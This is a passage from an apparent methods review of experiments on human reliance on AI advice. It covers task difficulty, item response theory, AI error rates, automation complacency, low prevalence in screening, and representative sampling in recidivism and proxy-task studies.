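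| Task | People alone | AI alone | Chances to help, per 100 cases | Chances to mislead, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | 98.7% | 83.3% | 0.3 | 16 |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 14 | 22 |
| Incomes, reoffending and dating | 64% | 70% | 25 | 19 |
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 33 | 15 |
| Visual puzzles | 24.6% | 60% | 45 | 10 |

The visual puzzles avoid the tissue samples' problem but have the opposite one. Each participant saw only ten puzzles and had about one chance to be misled away from a right answer. Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks are the most balanced. When people and the AI are equally accurate, chances to be misled are as common as chances to be corrected. Switching blindly to the AI's answer then leaves average accuracy unchanged, so any gain has to come from telling good advice from bad.

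Results from a small pilot can mislead. With 20 people, a case that 70% of people would get right could easily come out between 50% and 90%. If the experimenters then keep the cases with the lowest scores, some will have scored low by chance and will turn out easier in the main study. Existing data can help. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) published answers from people alone, AI alone and people with AI on 396 questions. It also found that the AI's accuracy when working alone failed to predict how accurate people were with its help, so testing the AI is no substitute for testing people.

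### Making the same task harder

Experimenters can make their existing cases harder instead of searching for harder ones. *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) describes an experiment in which 132 people sorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Almost anyone can do this with a clear photograph, so the researchers distorted the pictures with eight levels of noise. They also trained three AIs: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Each participant classified 192 images with one of these AIs and 64 without it.

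People improved with all three AIs, including the one that performed worse than they did alone. They came close to the score they would have got by always picking the better of their own answer and the AI's. The researchers credit people's familiarity with everyday objects, the feedback after each image, and having to say how confident they were. If the researchers are right, difficulty alone doesn't cause overreliance. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants, who judged unfamiliar cases and had feedback only during practice, made much poorer use of advice.

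Adding noise makes the answer harder to see without changing the question, so comparisons between difficulty levels are cleaner than comparisons between tasks. But noise can also make the AI less accurate, and it destroys information that no effort can recover. A noisy photograph is therefore more like a truly ambiguous scan than a long document that takes patience to check.

Experimenters can adjust the difficulty of the tissue-sample task in a similar way. An image with 1,200 dark cells and 1,300 light ones (48/52) would be much harder than the 40/60 images, and nothing else about the experiment would have to change.

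Even with a good set of images, some people will find them easy and others hard. An adaptive staircase adjusts the difficulty for each person. A common version makes the next image harder after two right answers in a row and easier after any wrong one. If p is the chance of a right answer, the difficulty settles where a step up and a step down are equally likely:

p² = 1/2, so p ≈ 71%

If the image gets harder only after three right answers in a row, accuracy (p) settles where p³ = 1/2, or at about 79%. If it got harder after every right answer, accuracy would settle at 50%, which is no use because people choosing between two options could score that by guessing.

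The experimenter should run the staircase before the advice appears and then fix the difficulty. If the staircase kept running, people who benefited from the advice would get harder images until their accuracy fell back to 71%. The benefit would then show up only in the difficulty of their images.

### What an answer can reveal

Why aim for the middle at all? Psychologists have a formal answer in item response theory, which they developed to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains. In a common version, the chance that a person answers an item correctly is

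P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − δ)))

- θ is the person's ability.
- δ is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability increases.

When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. With a = 1, someone whose ability is three units above the difficulty succeeds 95% of the time. The amount that one answer reveals about a person's ability, called its information, is a²P(1 − P), which is highest at P = 50%. At P = 99% it is about 1/25 as much, so 100 answers to items that easy reveal about as much as four answers to items with P = 50%. Good and excellent performers both get nearly all the easy items right, so their answers barely distinguish them.

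Guessing changes the target. If people who don't know the answer pick at random, their chance of success never falls below γ, which is 1 divided by the number of options:

P = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − δ)))

When people can guess the right answer by chance, the most informative success rate is above 50%. It is a little above the midpoint between chance and a perfect score, because a right answer is less informative when it is more likely to be a lucky guess.

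| Options | Success rate from guessing | Halfway to perfect | Most informative success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many to guess | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 56% | 60% |
| 4 | 25% | 63% | 68% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 81% |

Raw error rates from tasks with different numbers of options aren't comparable for the same reason. Subtracting γ from the success rate and dividing by 1 − γ removes the lucky guesses. Tsuchiya and Baba's 64% with two options and the 37.0% that Cohen and colleagues' first group scored with eight both become 28%. The 24.6% in Cohen and colleagues' second study becomes 14%, which is close to a floor. This correction is crude because people can often rule out some options, and a misleading case can push them below chance.

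The formula gives the best difficulty for measuring ability, but an experiment on advice also needs enough cases where the AI can help and enough where it can mislead. For two-option tasks, similar difficulty levels suit both aims fairly well. If people and the AI are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the AI can help in 16 of every 100 cases and mislead in another 16. If each is right 70% of the time, both numbers rise to 21. A success rate of 70–80% for people alone is therefore a sensible target when the main question is how well they judge advice.

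Item response models can also describe how well people do with the AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems to estimate each person's ability to work alone and with AI, accounting for the difficulty of each task. They concluded that the two abilities are distinct. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with the AI, but no better alone.

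Two people who both score 70% alone might score 75% and 90% with the same AI. Matching participants on their solo scores, as a staircase does, won't make them equally good at using advice. For the same reason, researchers can use a pilot without the AI to set the baseline error rate, but not to predict the result of the experiment.

According to Riedl and Weidmann, OpenAI's GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. They call this synergy, but it is augmentation, because the comparison is with people working alone. They also report that AI helped most on difficult tasks and among people with lower ability. Some of this pattern may be a ceiling effect.

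These models need plenty of data. Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that these models can distort conclusions about AI benchmarks when few AI models are tested or their abilities don't follow a normal distribution. The same caution makes sense for human participants. With 20 people in a group, reporting success rates for each level of difficulty is probably safer than estimating two abilities per person.

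### When the task is too hard

A task that is too hard can hide a benefit of AI advice as effectively as one that is too easy. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. They randomly gave 153 people either internet access alone or internet access plus the leading language models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

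This result leaves open whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without language models and 40.4% with them. Given the success rate they found without the models, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

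By the sample-size formula used earlier for easy tasks, an experiment needs more people to detect the same change in odds when the baseline success rate is near the floor. Doubling the odds of success from a baseline of 6.6% raises the success rate to 12.4%, and an experiment needs about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. From a baseline of 50%, doubling the odds raises the success rate to 67%, and about 130 people per group are enough.

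One task in the trial happened to be of medium difficulty. The completion rate was 55.3% without language models and 68.8% with them. The difference was just short of significance (p = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The models may have been more useful for this task, but a difference was also easiest to detect here.

Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran pilot tests but still misjudged how difficult the tasks would be. The core sequence was much harder than they expected, and the task that more than half of people completed was easier. They recommend larger pilots or more time for participants to finish.

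They also recorded how far people got, which is useful when few people finish. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the group with language models reached the step. In a statistical model of this progress, the probability that language models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This suggests a benefit that the completion rates couldn't show, though getting further isn't the same as finishing. Newer language models might help more.

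### The most informative difficulty or the real one?

Hong and colleagues could have detected smaller effects by making their tasks easier. But if beginners really do fail at this kind of work more than 90% of the time, the low success rate is realistic, and a study with easier tasks would answer a different question.

The same conflict arises when people make few errors without the AI. Suppose the doctors in a clinic get 7% of their cases wrong. An experiment with harder cases, of which they get 25% wrong, would reveal more about how they use advice, but its average result wouldn't apply to the clinic. Using ordinary cases would fix that, but the experiment might then need thousands of decisions to detect an effect.

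Experimenters can get much of both difficulty and realism by including more hard cases than occur in the clinic, reporting results for each level of difficulty, and then weighting those results by how common each level is in practice. The expected overall change in accuracy is the sum of w × Δ over all levels, where w is a level's share of real cases and Δ is the change in accuracy that advice produces at that level.

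Here is an example with invented numbers. The experiment has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard cases.

| Cases | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Change | Share in the experiment | Share in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 96% | −2 | 33.3% | 80% |
| Medium | 80% | 86% | +6 | 33.3% | 15% |
| Hard | 55% | 67% | +12 | 33.3% | 5% |

In the experiment, advice raises accuracy from 77.7% to 83.0%, a gain of 5.3 points. In the clinic, the expected change is

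0.80 × (−2) + 0.15 × 6 + 0.05 × 12 = −0.1 points

The gain disappears because the clinic has so many easy cases, on which the AI's advice occasionally leads people to change a right answer to a wrong one. A specialist centre whose cases are 40% easy, 35% medium and 25% hard could expect a gain of 4.3 points from the same software. The clinic might still benefit if doctors saw the advice only on cases they found difficult, which readers couldn't tell from the overall average.

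Reweighting also changes which results need to be precise. If the change at each level has a standard error of 1 point, the clinic's estimate has a 95% margin of about ±1.6 points, nearly all of it from the easy cases. The estimate for this clinic is most precise when about three fifths of the cases in the experiment are easy. An experiment meant mainly to study how people judge advice should use mostly medium and hard cases, because each easy case reveals little about that judgment.

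The calculation requires knowing the real mix of easy and hard cases, which experimenters could estimate by giving the clinic's own doctors a random sample of past cases without the AI. The cases have to be easy or hard for those doctors, because a scan that puzzles a student may be obvious to them. The experimenters should also sort the cases using answers from a separate group. If they use the same answers for sorting and for the baseline, cases that people got right by luck will count as easy, and advice will seem to do more harm on those cases than it does.

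The hardest assumption to check is that people treat an easy case the same way whatever cases surround it. Someone who has just struggled with several hard scans may come to depend on the AI and follow it on an easy one too. In the clinic, where four cases in five are easy, the same person might trust their own eyes more, or might stop looking carefully. The experimenters can test this by giving a second group the real mix and checking whether its results on easy cases match the first group's.

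## How often should the AI be wrong, and how rare should positive cases be?

In most experiments on AI advice, the AI makes far more mistakes than anyone would accept from a product, and the condition people are looking for is far more common than in real life. Experimenters do this because they can't study how people respond to something that hardly ever happens. But both choices may change how people behave, so the results may not hold for a very accurate AI or a rare disease.

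### Why experimenters add errors

If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, someone who sees 60 cases has a 55% chance of seeing no mistakes (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). Participants in the tissue-sample experiments saw ten mistakes. Seeing that many from this AI would take about 1,000 cases, or nearly three hours at the experiments' pace of about six images a minute.

Experimenters therefore write the AI's mistakes themselves or pick cases that it gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, picked hotel reviews on which their AI was right only half the time. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, stayed closer to their model's real accuracy of 86%. They divided 50 short biographies into blocks of five, with one wrong prediction per block, so participants saw an AI that was right 80% of the time.

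In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) used advice that was right half the time. They showed 295 online participants 80 faces, half of them real and half AI-generated, and asked which were real. Each face came with a prediction, which the researchers attributed to an AI for some participants and to humans for the others. They chose faces that 64–84% of people had classified correctly in an earlier study.

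Advice that is right half the time on a question like this contains no information, so nobody could gain by following it blindly. But it makes the comparison cleaner. Each face appeared with right advice for some participants and wrong advice for others, so a difference between the two groups' answers can't come from the faces.

Participants agreed with the AI on 30.5 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.9 of the 40 where it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the advice strategically, but people who ignored it would also agree with it more often when it was right, because they can classify many of the faces themselves. If they got 67% right alone, the paper's baseline, they would agree with about 27 right predictions and 13 wrong ones, so the advice added roughly four agreements in each set of 40.

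Whether this reflects good judgment depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 67%, people switched to right advice in about 28% of the cases where it could help them and to wrong advice in about 18% of the cases where it could mislead them. The paper also lists average scores of 71–73% for the chosen faces in the earlier study. With a baseline of 72%, the two figures become 15% and 23%, which suggests that wrong advice persuaded people more easily than right advice did. No group in this experiment worked alone, so it can't show which baseline is right.

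The table compares the error rates in several experiments with those of an AI that is wrong 1% of the time.

| Advice | Share of advice that is wrong | Mistakes each person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson and colleagues, faces | 50% | 40 in 80 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, hotel reviews | 50% | 8 in 16 |
| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles | 40% | 4 in 10 |
| Zhang, Tong and colleagues, biographies | 20% | 10 in 50 |
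| Vicente and Matute, tissue samples | 17% | 10 in 60 |
| An AI that is 99% accurate | 1% | 0.6 in 60, on average |

Some automated systems in use are much more reliable than any of these. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours. That figure counts failures per hour rather than wrong answers per case, so it isn't a realistic standard for software that reads scans. The error rate of such software is hard to establish once it is in use, because nobody learns the right answer to many of the cases it clears. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, for example, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) counted a mammogram as normal only if the patient showed no evidence of cancer for at least two years afterwards.

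An AI that is wrong too often may not be worth using. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites Wickens and Dixon's estimate that automation may do more harm than good when its reliability falls below about 70–75%. This can't be a fixed threshold, though. Cohen and colleagues' AI was only 60% accurate, yet people who saw its answers got more than twice as many puzzles right as people who worked alone.

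### When automation rarely fails

Aviation researchers have long studied the opposite problem, in which a system works so well that the people supervising it stop checking. They call this complacency. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), a review of the research, quotes a definition from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports from pilots and others. The definition describes complacency as self-satisfaction that can make people less vigilant because they wrongly assume the system is fine.

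In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, participants detected substantially fewer failures when reliability stayed constant. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very well, and reliability made no difference.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. One group in a flight simulator tracked a target, managed fuel and watched the engine at the same time. Another group only watched the engine, and a third did a simple visual monitoring task. People doing all three flight tasks were worse at noticing the automation's single failure than at noticing engine malfunctions under manual control. They were also more likely to notice the failure in the first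 ten minutes than in the last ten. The same was true of people doing the simple visual task, but people who only watched the engine did equally well in both periods.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while checking several displays for failures. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. As the system's reliability increased, people trusted it more and monitored it less well. Their monitoring also got worse as they gained experience, which a single short session would miss. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, reports very similar results, but it appears to describe the same two studies, so it isn't separate evidence.

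People can still miss failures when automation fails often. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task manually.

In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, and detected failures about equally well on all of them. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention roughly equally between the displays. Since everyone watched all the displays, errors on the 70% display may have kept people alert to the others, so we can't infer from this result how well people would monitor if every display were 95% reliable.

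These experiments may also exaggerate the problem for people whose only job is to judge one case at a time. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Participants in experiments on AI advice usually have no other tasks. A doctor who also has to answer the phone and see waiting patients is more like the pilots in the simulator.

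Zhang, Zhou and colleagues varied reliability in a task that more closely resembles AI advice. In their first experiment, 36 students decided whether shapes looked more like a circle or an ellipse. Each student judged 400 shapes with an aid that was right 82% of the time, 400 with one that was right 50% of the time and 400 alone. The aids helped on difficult shapes but didn't make decisions more efficient, by a measure based on response times. In the second experiment, aids of different reliability appeared in random order, which made it harder for students to learn which to trust. Reliability then had less effect, and it mattered more whether the particular suggestion was right.

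The first experiment probably understates overreliance. The researchers excluded four students who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the more reliable aid was wrong, taking this as a sign of inattention. But because the task had only two possible answers, these students must have followed the wrong suggestion more than half the time, which is also how someone who relied too much on the aid would behave.

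### Which way do frequent errors bias the results?

If people check a reliable AI less carefully, an experiment with frequent AI errors will underestimate how likely they are to follow any particular mistake, but it will still overestimate how many errors the AI causes in total. At the error rates in the tissue-sample task, the AI would cause about 58 errors per 1,000 cases. An AI that is wrong in 1% of cases would cause at most ten, even if people followed every mistake.

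Frequent errors may also make good advice look less useful, because people who have seen the AI fail repeatedly may start to reject it when it is right. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues cite research by Madhavan and others, which found that mistakes on easy tasks are particularly damaging to trust because people notice them more easily. An AI that is often wrong on an easy task could therefore produce more underreliance than a better AI on a harder task.

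People don't always stop relying on an AI when they see it make mistakes. Most of Vicente and Matute's participants noticed the AI's mistakes, but many kept copying it. Zhang, Tong and colleagues found that overreliance increased during the session even though every block contained a mistake. According to their statistical model, it rose by about 13 percentage points between the first block and the last. People also spent less time on each biography as the session went on, which suggests they were putting in less effort. But the study had only 47 participants, split between four conditions, and overreliance fell slightly in one of them.

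Experimenters can better imitate a reliable AI by giving people a long run of correct advice followed by one mistake. Each person then provides only one useful answer, but if about 35% follow the mistake, 90 people are enough to estimate this to within 10 percentage points. The design measures only how people respond to a first mistake, and they may be more careful afterwards. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested this with a fault-diagnosis aid. They varied how long people used the aid before it failed and whether the failure was its first or second, and found that experiencing a failure had particularly strong effects.

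Telling people that the AI is reliable isn't a good substitute for letting them experience it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe a study by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which people heard that a system was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, although it was 75% reliable for everyone. Those who heard 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those who heard 90% came closer to the truth.

An AI's reliability can also change after people have learned to trust it, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* (2026) uses data from an experiment in which people inspected phone screens for scratches with an aid that became less reliable without warning. It estimates how much worse the aid had to get before half of them would report a failure, rather than only when they noticed.

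### Errors that form a pattern

An average error rate doesn't show which cases the AI gets wrong. In the tissue-sample task, all the errors were on one kind of image. Pearson and colleagues spread the wrong predictions over all kinds of faces, so nothing about a face indicated whether the advice was wrong.

If the AI's errors are concentrated in one type of case, people can learn to ignore its advice on that type and accept it on everything else. With scattered errors, they can only check each case or decide how far to trust the AI in general.

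But without feedback, people can also learn the wrong lesson from a pattern, as some of the tissue-sample participants seem to have done. Scattered errors have no pattern to learn, so an experiment that uses them can't show whether people would pick up a consistent bias from the AI and keep it after they stop using it.

Real AI systems probably make both kinds of error. A system might do badly on scans from one type of machine and also make occasional mistakes that nobody can explain. Experimenters who scatter all the errors may underestimate how well experienced users can work around the AI's weaknesses, while those who concentrate all the errors and give no feedback may overestimate how often such users would be misled.

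Experimenters could test this by keeping the AI's accuracy the same and changing only which images it gets wrong. Half the participants would see ten errors on one type of image, and the other half would see ten errors spread over every type. If half of each group also got feedback, the experiment could show whether people need feedback to make use of a pattern. The images the AI gets wrong should be equally difficult in every group, or the effect of a pattern can't be separated from the effect of harder images.

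### When positive cases are rare

Prevalence, the share of cases in which the condition is present, can vary independently of the AI's error rate. In the tissue-sample task, half the images were positive. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America, and contrasts this with laboratory search tasks, where the target is usually present half the time.

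People miss more targets when the targets are rare. Earlier researchers had found this with brief signals, which people could miss just by looking away. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found the same effect in visual searches where people could look at each picture for as long as they wanted.

Evans and colleagues tested whether this also happens to radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones into the routine work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases, half of them cancers, in a laboratory session of about three hours.

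| | In the clinic, about 1% prevalence | In the laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was significant, but the difference in false alarms wasn't. The 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic were visible, since all six laboratory readers found the same seven and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

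The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. That is reasonable, but people can also try harder when they know researchers are scoring them. Evans and colleagues considered a perfect test impossible because clinicians would notice at once if cancers became common in their normal work, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would need thousands of normal scans.

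Gur and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. Evans and colleagues report that Gur's group found in a laboratory study that prevalence didn't change the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen positive case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for a reader who guesses and 1 for one who separates the two kinds of case perfectly.

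But the AUC measures only how well readers rank the cases, not how suspicious a case has to look before they act on it. Readers who become more reluctant to call a scan abnormal will miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, even if their ranking stays the same. Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits this explanation. The two groups' results are therefore compatible.

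Radiologists' greater reluctance to call a case abnormal may not fully explain their misses in the clinic. In the standard model from signal detection theory, if their ability stayed the same and false alarms fell from 27% to 20%, misses would have risen from 12% to about 17%, but they rose to 30%. Perhaps the radiologists also stopped searching sooner. However, the 20% false-alarm rate comes from only 50 normal cases. If the true false-alarm rate was closer to 12%, which is within the margin of error, reluctance alone could account for most of the increase in misses.

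Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested a possible remedy, inserting extra cases with known tumours so that tumours would seem less rare. In two laboratory experiments, they compared this with the Australian practice of having two people read each scan. The first experiment gave evidence that the extra cases changed how willing people were to report a tumour, but neither gave convincing evidence that people got better at telling tumours from normal tissue.

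Prevalence may also affect how people respond to AI advice. At 50% prevalence, readers expect to find many positive cases, so they are probably quicker to accept an alert and more likely to question an all-clear. At 1% prevalence, when the AI misses a cancer, its all-clear matches what the reader already expects. A laboratory study at 50% prevalence could therefore underestimate how often radiologists would accept the AI's misses in practice, as well as how often they would miss cancers without it.

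### The same AI at 50% and 1% prevalence

Prevalence also changes how likely an alert is to be correct, even if the AI works equally well. Suppose an AI flags 90% of positive cases (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of negative cases (its specificity). Here is how it would do on 1,000 cases.

| | 50% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 500 | 10 |
| Positive cases the AI flags | 450 | 9 |
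| Positive cases the AI misses | 50 | 1 |
| Negative cases the AI flags | 50 | 99 |
| All alerts | 500 | 108 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 10% | 92% |
| Share of all-clears that are wrong | 10% | 0.1% |

In general, with a prevalence of π,

share of alerts that are false = (1 − specificity)(1 − π) / [(1 − specificity)(1 − π) + sensitivity × π]

The AI is right on 900 of the 1,000 cases at both levels of prevalence. But someone who treats every alert as a diagnosis will be right about 9 in 10 alerts in the experiment and only 1 in 12 in the clinic. The correlation between the AI's advice and the truth, which Brunswik called ecological validity, falls from 0.8 to about 0.26.

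An alert can still be useful at 1% prevalence. It raises the chance that the patient has the disease from 1% to 8%, which may be a good reason to order another test. If doctors can answer only "positive" or "negative", the experiment can't distinguish a doctor who would order that test from one who would tell the patient she has cancer.

The mix of AI errors also changes with prevalence. At 50% prevalence, the AI makes as many misses as false alarms, but at 1% it makes 99 false alarms for every miss. A single figure for overreliance in the clinic would therefore almost entirely reflect how often people accept false alarms, even though a missed cancer is usually much worse. Researchers should report separately how often people accept each kind of error.

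Researchers can use the reweighting method from the clinic example to adjust for the different mix of positive and negative cases, but this assumes that people would treat each case the same way at both prevalences. Evans and colleagues' results suggest that they wouldn't. Lowering the prevalence in a short experiment doesn't solve the problem either, because with 60 cases at 1% prevalence, only about one participant in 17 would see this AI miss a positive case.

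Researchers can more easily make an experiment realistic if doctors review only the cases the AI flags. In this example, about 8% of flagged cases are positive, so a session of 100 would include about eight positives. The doctors would never see the positive cases the AI missed, so researchers would have to count those separately.

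## Which features of the real decision must the study keep?

Brunswik's representative design requires experimenters to sample situations as carefully as they sample people. Suppose 500 radiologists read the same 20 scans, which a researcher chose because they looked interesting. The results may hold for other radiologists but not for other scans.

### Sampling cases as well as people

To follow Brunswik's advice, experimenters first have to define the set of decisions they want to learn about, such as the readings of every screening mammogram one hospital took last year. Then they draw cases at random from that set instead of writing them or picking them by hand.

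Random draws from real cases preserve the correlations between features. Older defendants, for example, have had more time to collect convictions. An experimenter who invents defendants by combining every age with every number of convictions will create as many 19-year-olds with 15 convictions as 50-year-olds with 15. A rule of thumb that works well in court could fail on these invented defendants.

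The number of cases also limits what a study can show. If an AI is right on 65% of a random sample of 50 cases, its accuracy on all such cases could plausibly be from 52% to 78%. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to 62–68%. Recruiting more people to judge the same 50 cases doesn't narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from sampling so few cases.

If a random sample contains too few hard or positive cases, experimenters can add more and reweight the results, as in the clinic example. But reweighting can't make the Lindsay Syndrome tissue samples representative, because the syndrome is fictional and there are no real images for them to represent.

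### Predicting who will be arrested again

Dressel and Farid (2018) chose their cases in nearly the way Brunswik wanted. For *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, they took a random 1,000 of about 7,200 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each of 400 online participants read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. Dressel and Farid then compared these predictions with those of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

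Participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. About 20 people judged each defendant, and pooling their answers raised accuracy to 67%. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) emphasised that participants saw only seven facts about each defendant, while COMPAS uses 137. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* describes commentators who cited the study to argue that tools like COMPAS are no more accurate than lay people, which could give American courts a reason to exclude expert testimony based on them.

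Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues objected in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (September 2018) that the experiment had "loaded the deck" for lay people. The descriptions contained almost nothing except good predictors of reoffending, whereas a judge has to find these among victim statements, family circumstances and much else. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. Holsinger and colleagues added that COMPAS had outperformed the individual participants by a small but statistically significant margin. The comparison with individuals seems fairer for a judge who decides alone. Several of the critics had spent their careers on risk assessment, though they declared no ties to COMPAS or its maker.

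Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested some of these objections in four experiments with 645 people. They randomly chose who received feedback. They also varied the prevalence of reoffending, partly by asking about either any new arrest or an arrest for a violent crime, using the same 1,000 Florida defendants. Within two years, police had arrested 48% of the defendants for a new crime of any kind and 11% for a violent one. The table shows how often each prediction was right. For people with feedback, it counts only the last 10 of their 50 answers, after they had time to learn.

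| Question | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest (48% prevalence) | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| Arrest for a violent crime (11% prevalence) | 83% | 60% | 89% |

The first row confirms Dressel and Farid's result. Their critics Holsinger and colleagues had expected people to do much worse without feedback, but on the original question people did only 2 points worse without it. When prevalence was lower, people were 6 points behind COMPAS with feedback and 29 points behind without it.

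The reason is that people predicted violent arrests far too often. They were wrong about 40% of the defendants, but only 11% of defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so people must have wrongly predicted a violent arrest for at least 29%. Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told them how common such arrests were, but only people who got feedback learned to predict fewer.

COMPAS's 89% accuracy is no better than someone would get by predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured how well people and tools ranked offenders by risk, using two groups of offenders for whom they had more information. Some participants saw only age, sex and number of past arrests, while others read about ten risk factors, such as employment and drug use.

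The extra information made little difference to people's rankings but improved those of a statistical model. In one group, 9% went back to prison. The half that people with the extra information rated riskiest contained 58% of them, while a random half would contain 50%. The half rated riskiest by the LSI-R, a checklist used in prisons and probation, contained 74%, and the model's riskiest half contained 80%. All the added facts were relevant to reoffending, so the experiment didn't test the critics' claim that irrelevant details mislead judges.

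The evidence is strongest for feedback and information, because Lin and colleagues assigned both at random. They varied prevalence by changing the question or the group of offenders, so something else about violent crime could have contributed to the 29-point gap. Scientific American reported that researchers from a previous study disputed the results. Neither experiment tested judges.

Neither experiment gave people the tool's advice, but the results show how much these choices could affect an experiment that did. People who switched to the tool's answer in 31% of disagreements, regardless of who was right, would gain about 0.3 points on the original question with feedback and 9 points on the violence question without it. A label reading "no arrest" on every case would produce the same 9-point gain, even though that gain would look like strong evidence for the software.

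### Making a decision or predicting the AI's

A study can keep the cases from the real decision but give people a different task. Researchers who want to know whether an explanation is clear often ask people to predict what the AI will decide. This is called a proxy task because it stands in for the decision people would really make. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether proxy tasks give the same results as the decisions they stand in for.

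Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained half its answers with four photographs of similar meals and the other half with a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's answer and explanation on the screen.

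| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

A designer who relied on the proxy task would have concluded that the two explanations worked equally well and that people preferred the one showing similar meals. When people made their own decisions, the explanation showing similar meals helped them resist the AI's mistakes, but they preferred the one showing ingredients.

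Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy task forced people to study the explanations, since they couldn't answer without them. People judging the meals could skip an explanation that took effort and accept the AI's answer. When 11 other people judged the meals while thinking aloud, eight preferred being shown similar meals, as in the proxy task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, though 11 people are too few to settle this.

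The two experiments differed in more than the question participants answered. People who predicted the AI's answer also saw the meal's true fat content, and they earned $2 instead of $5. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but the repeats kept all these differences, so they can't separate the effects of each one.

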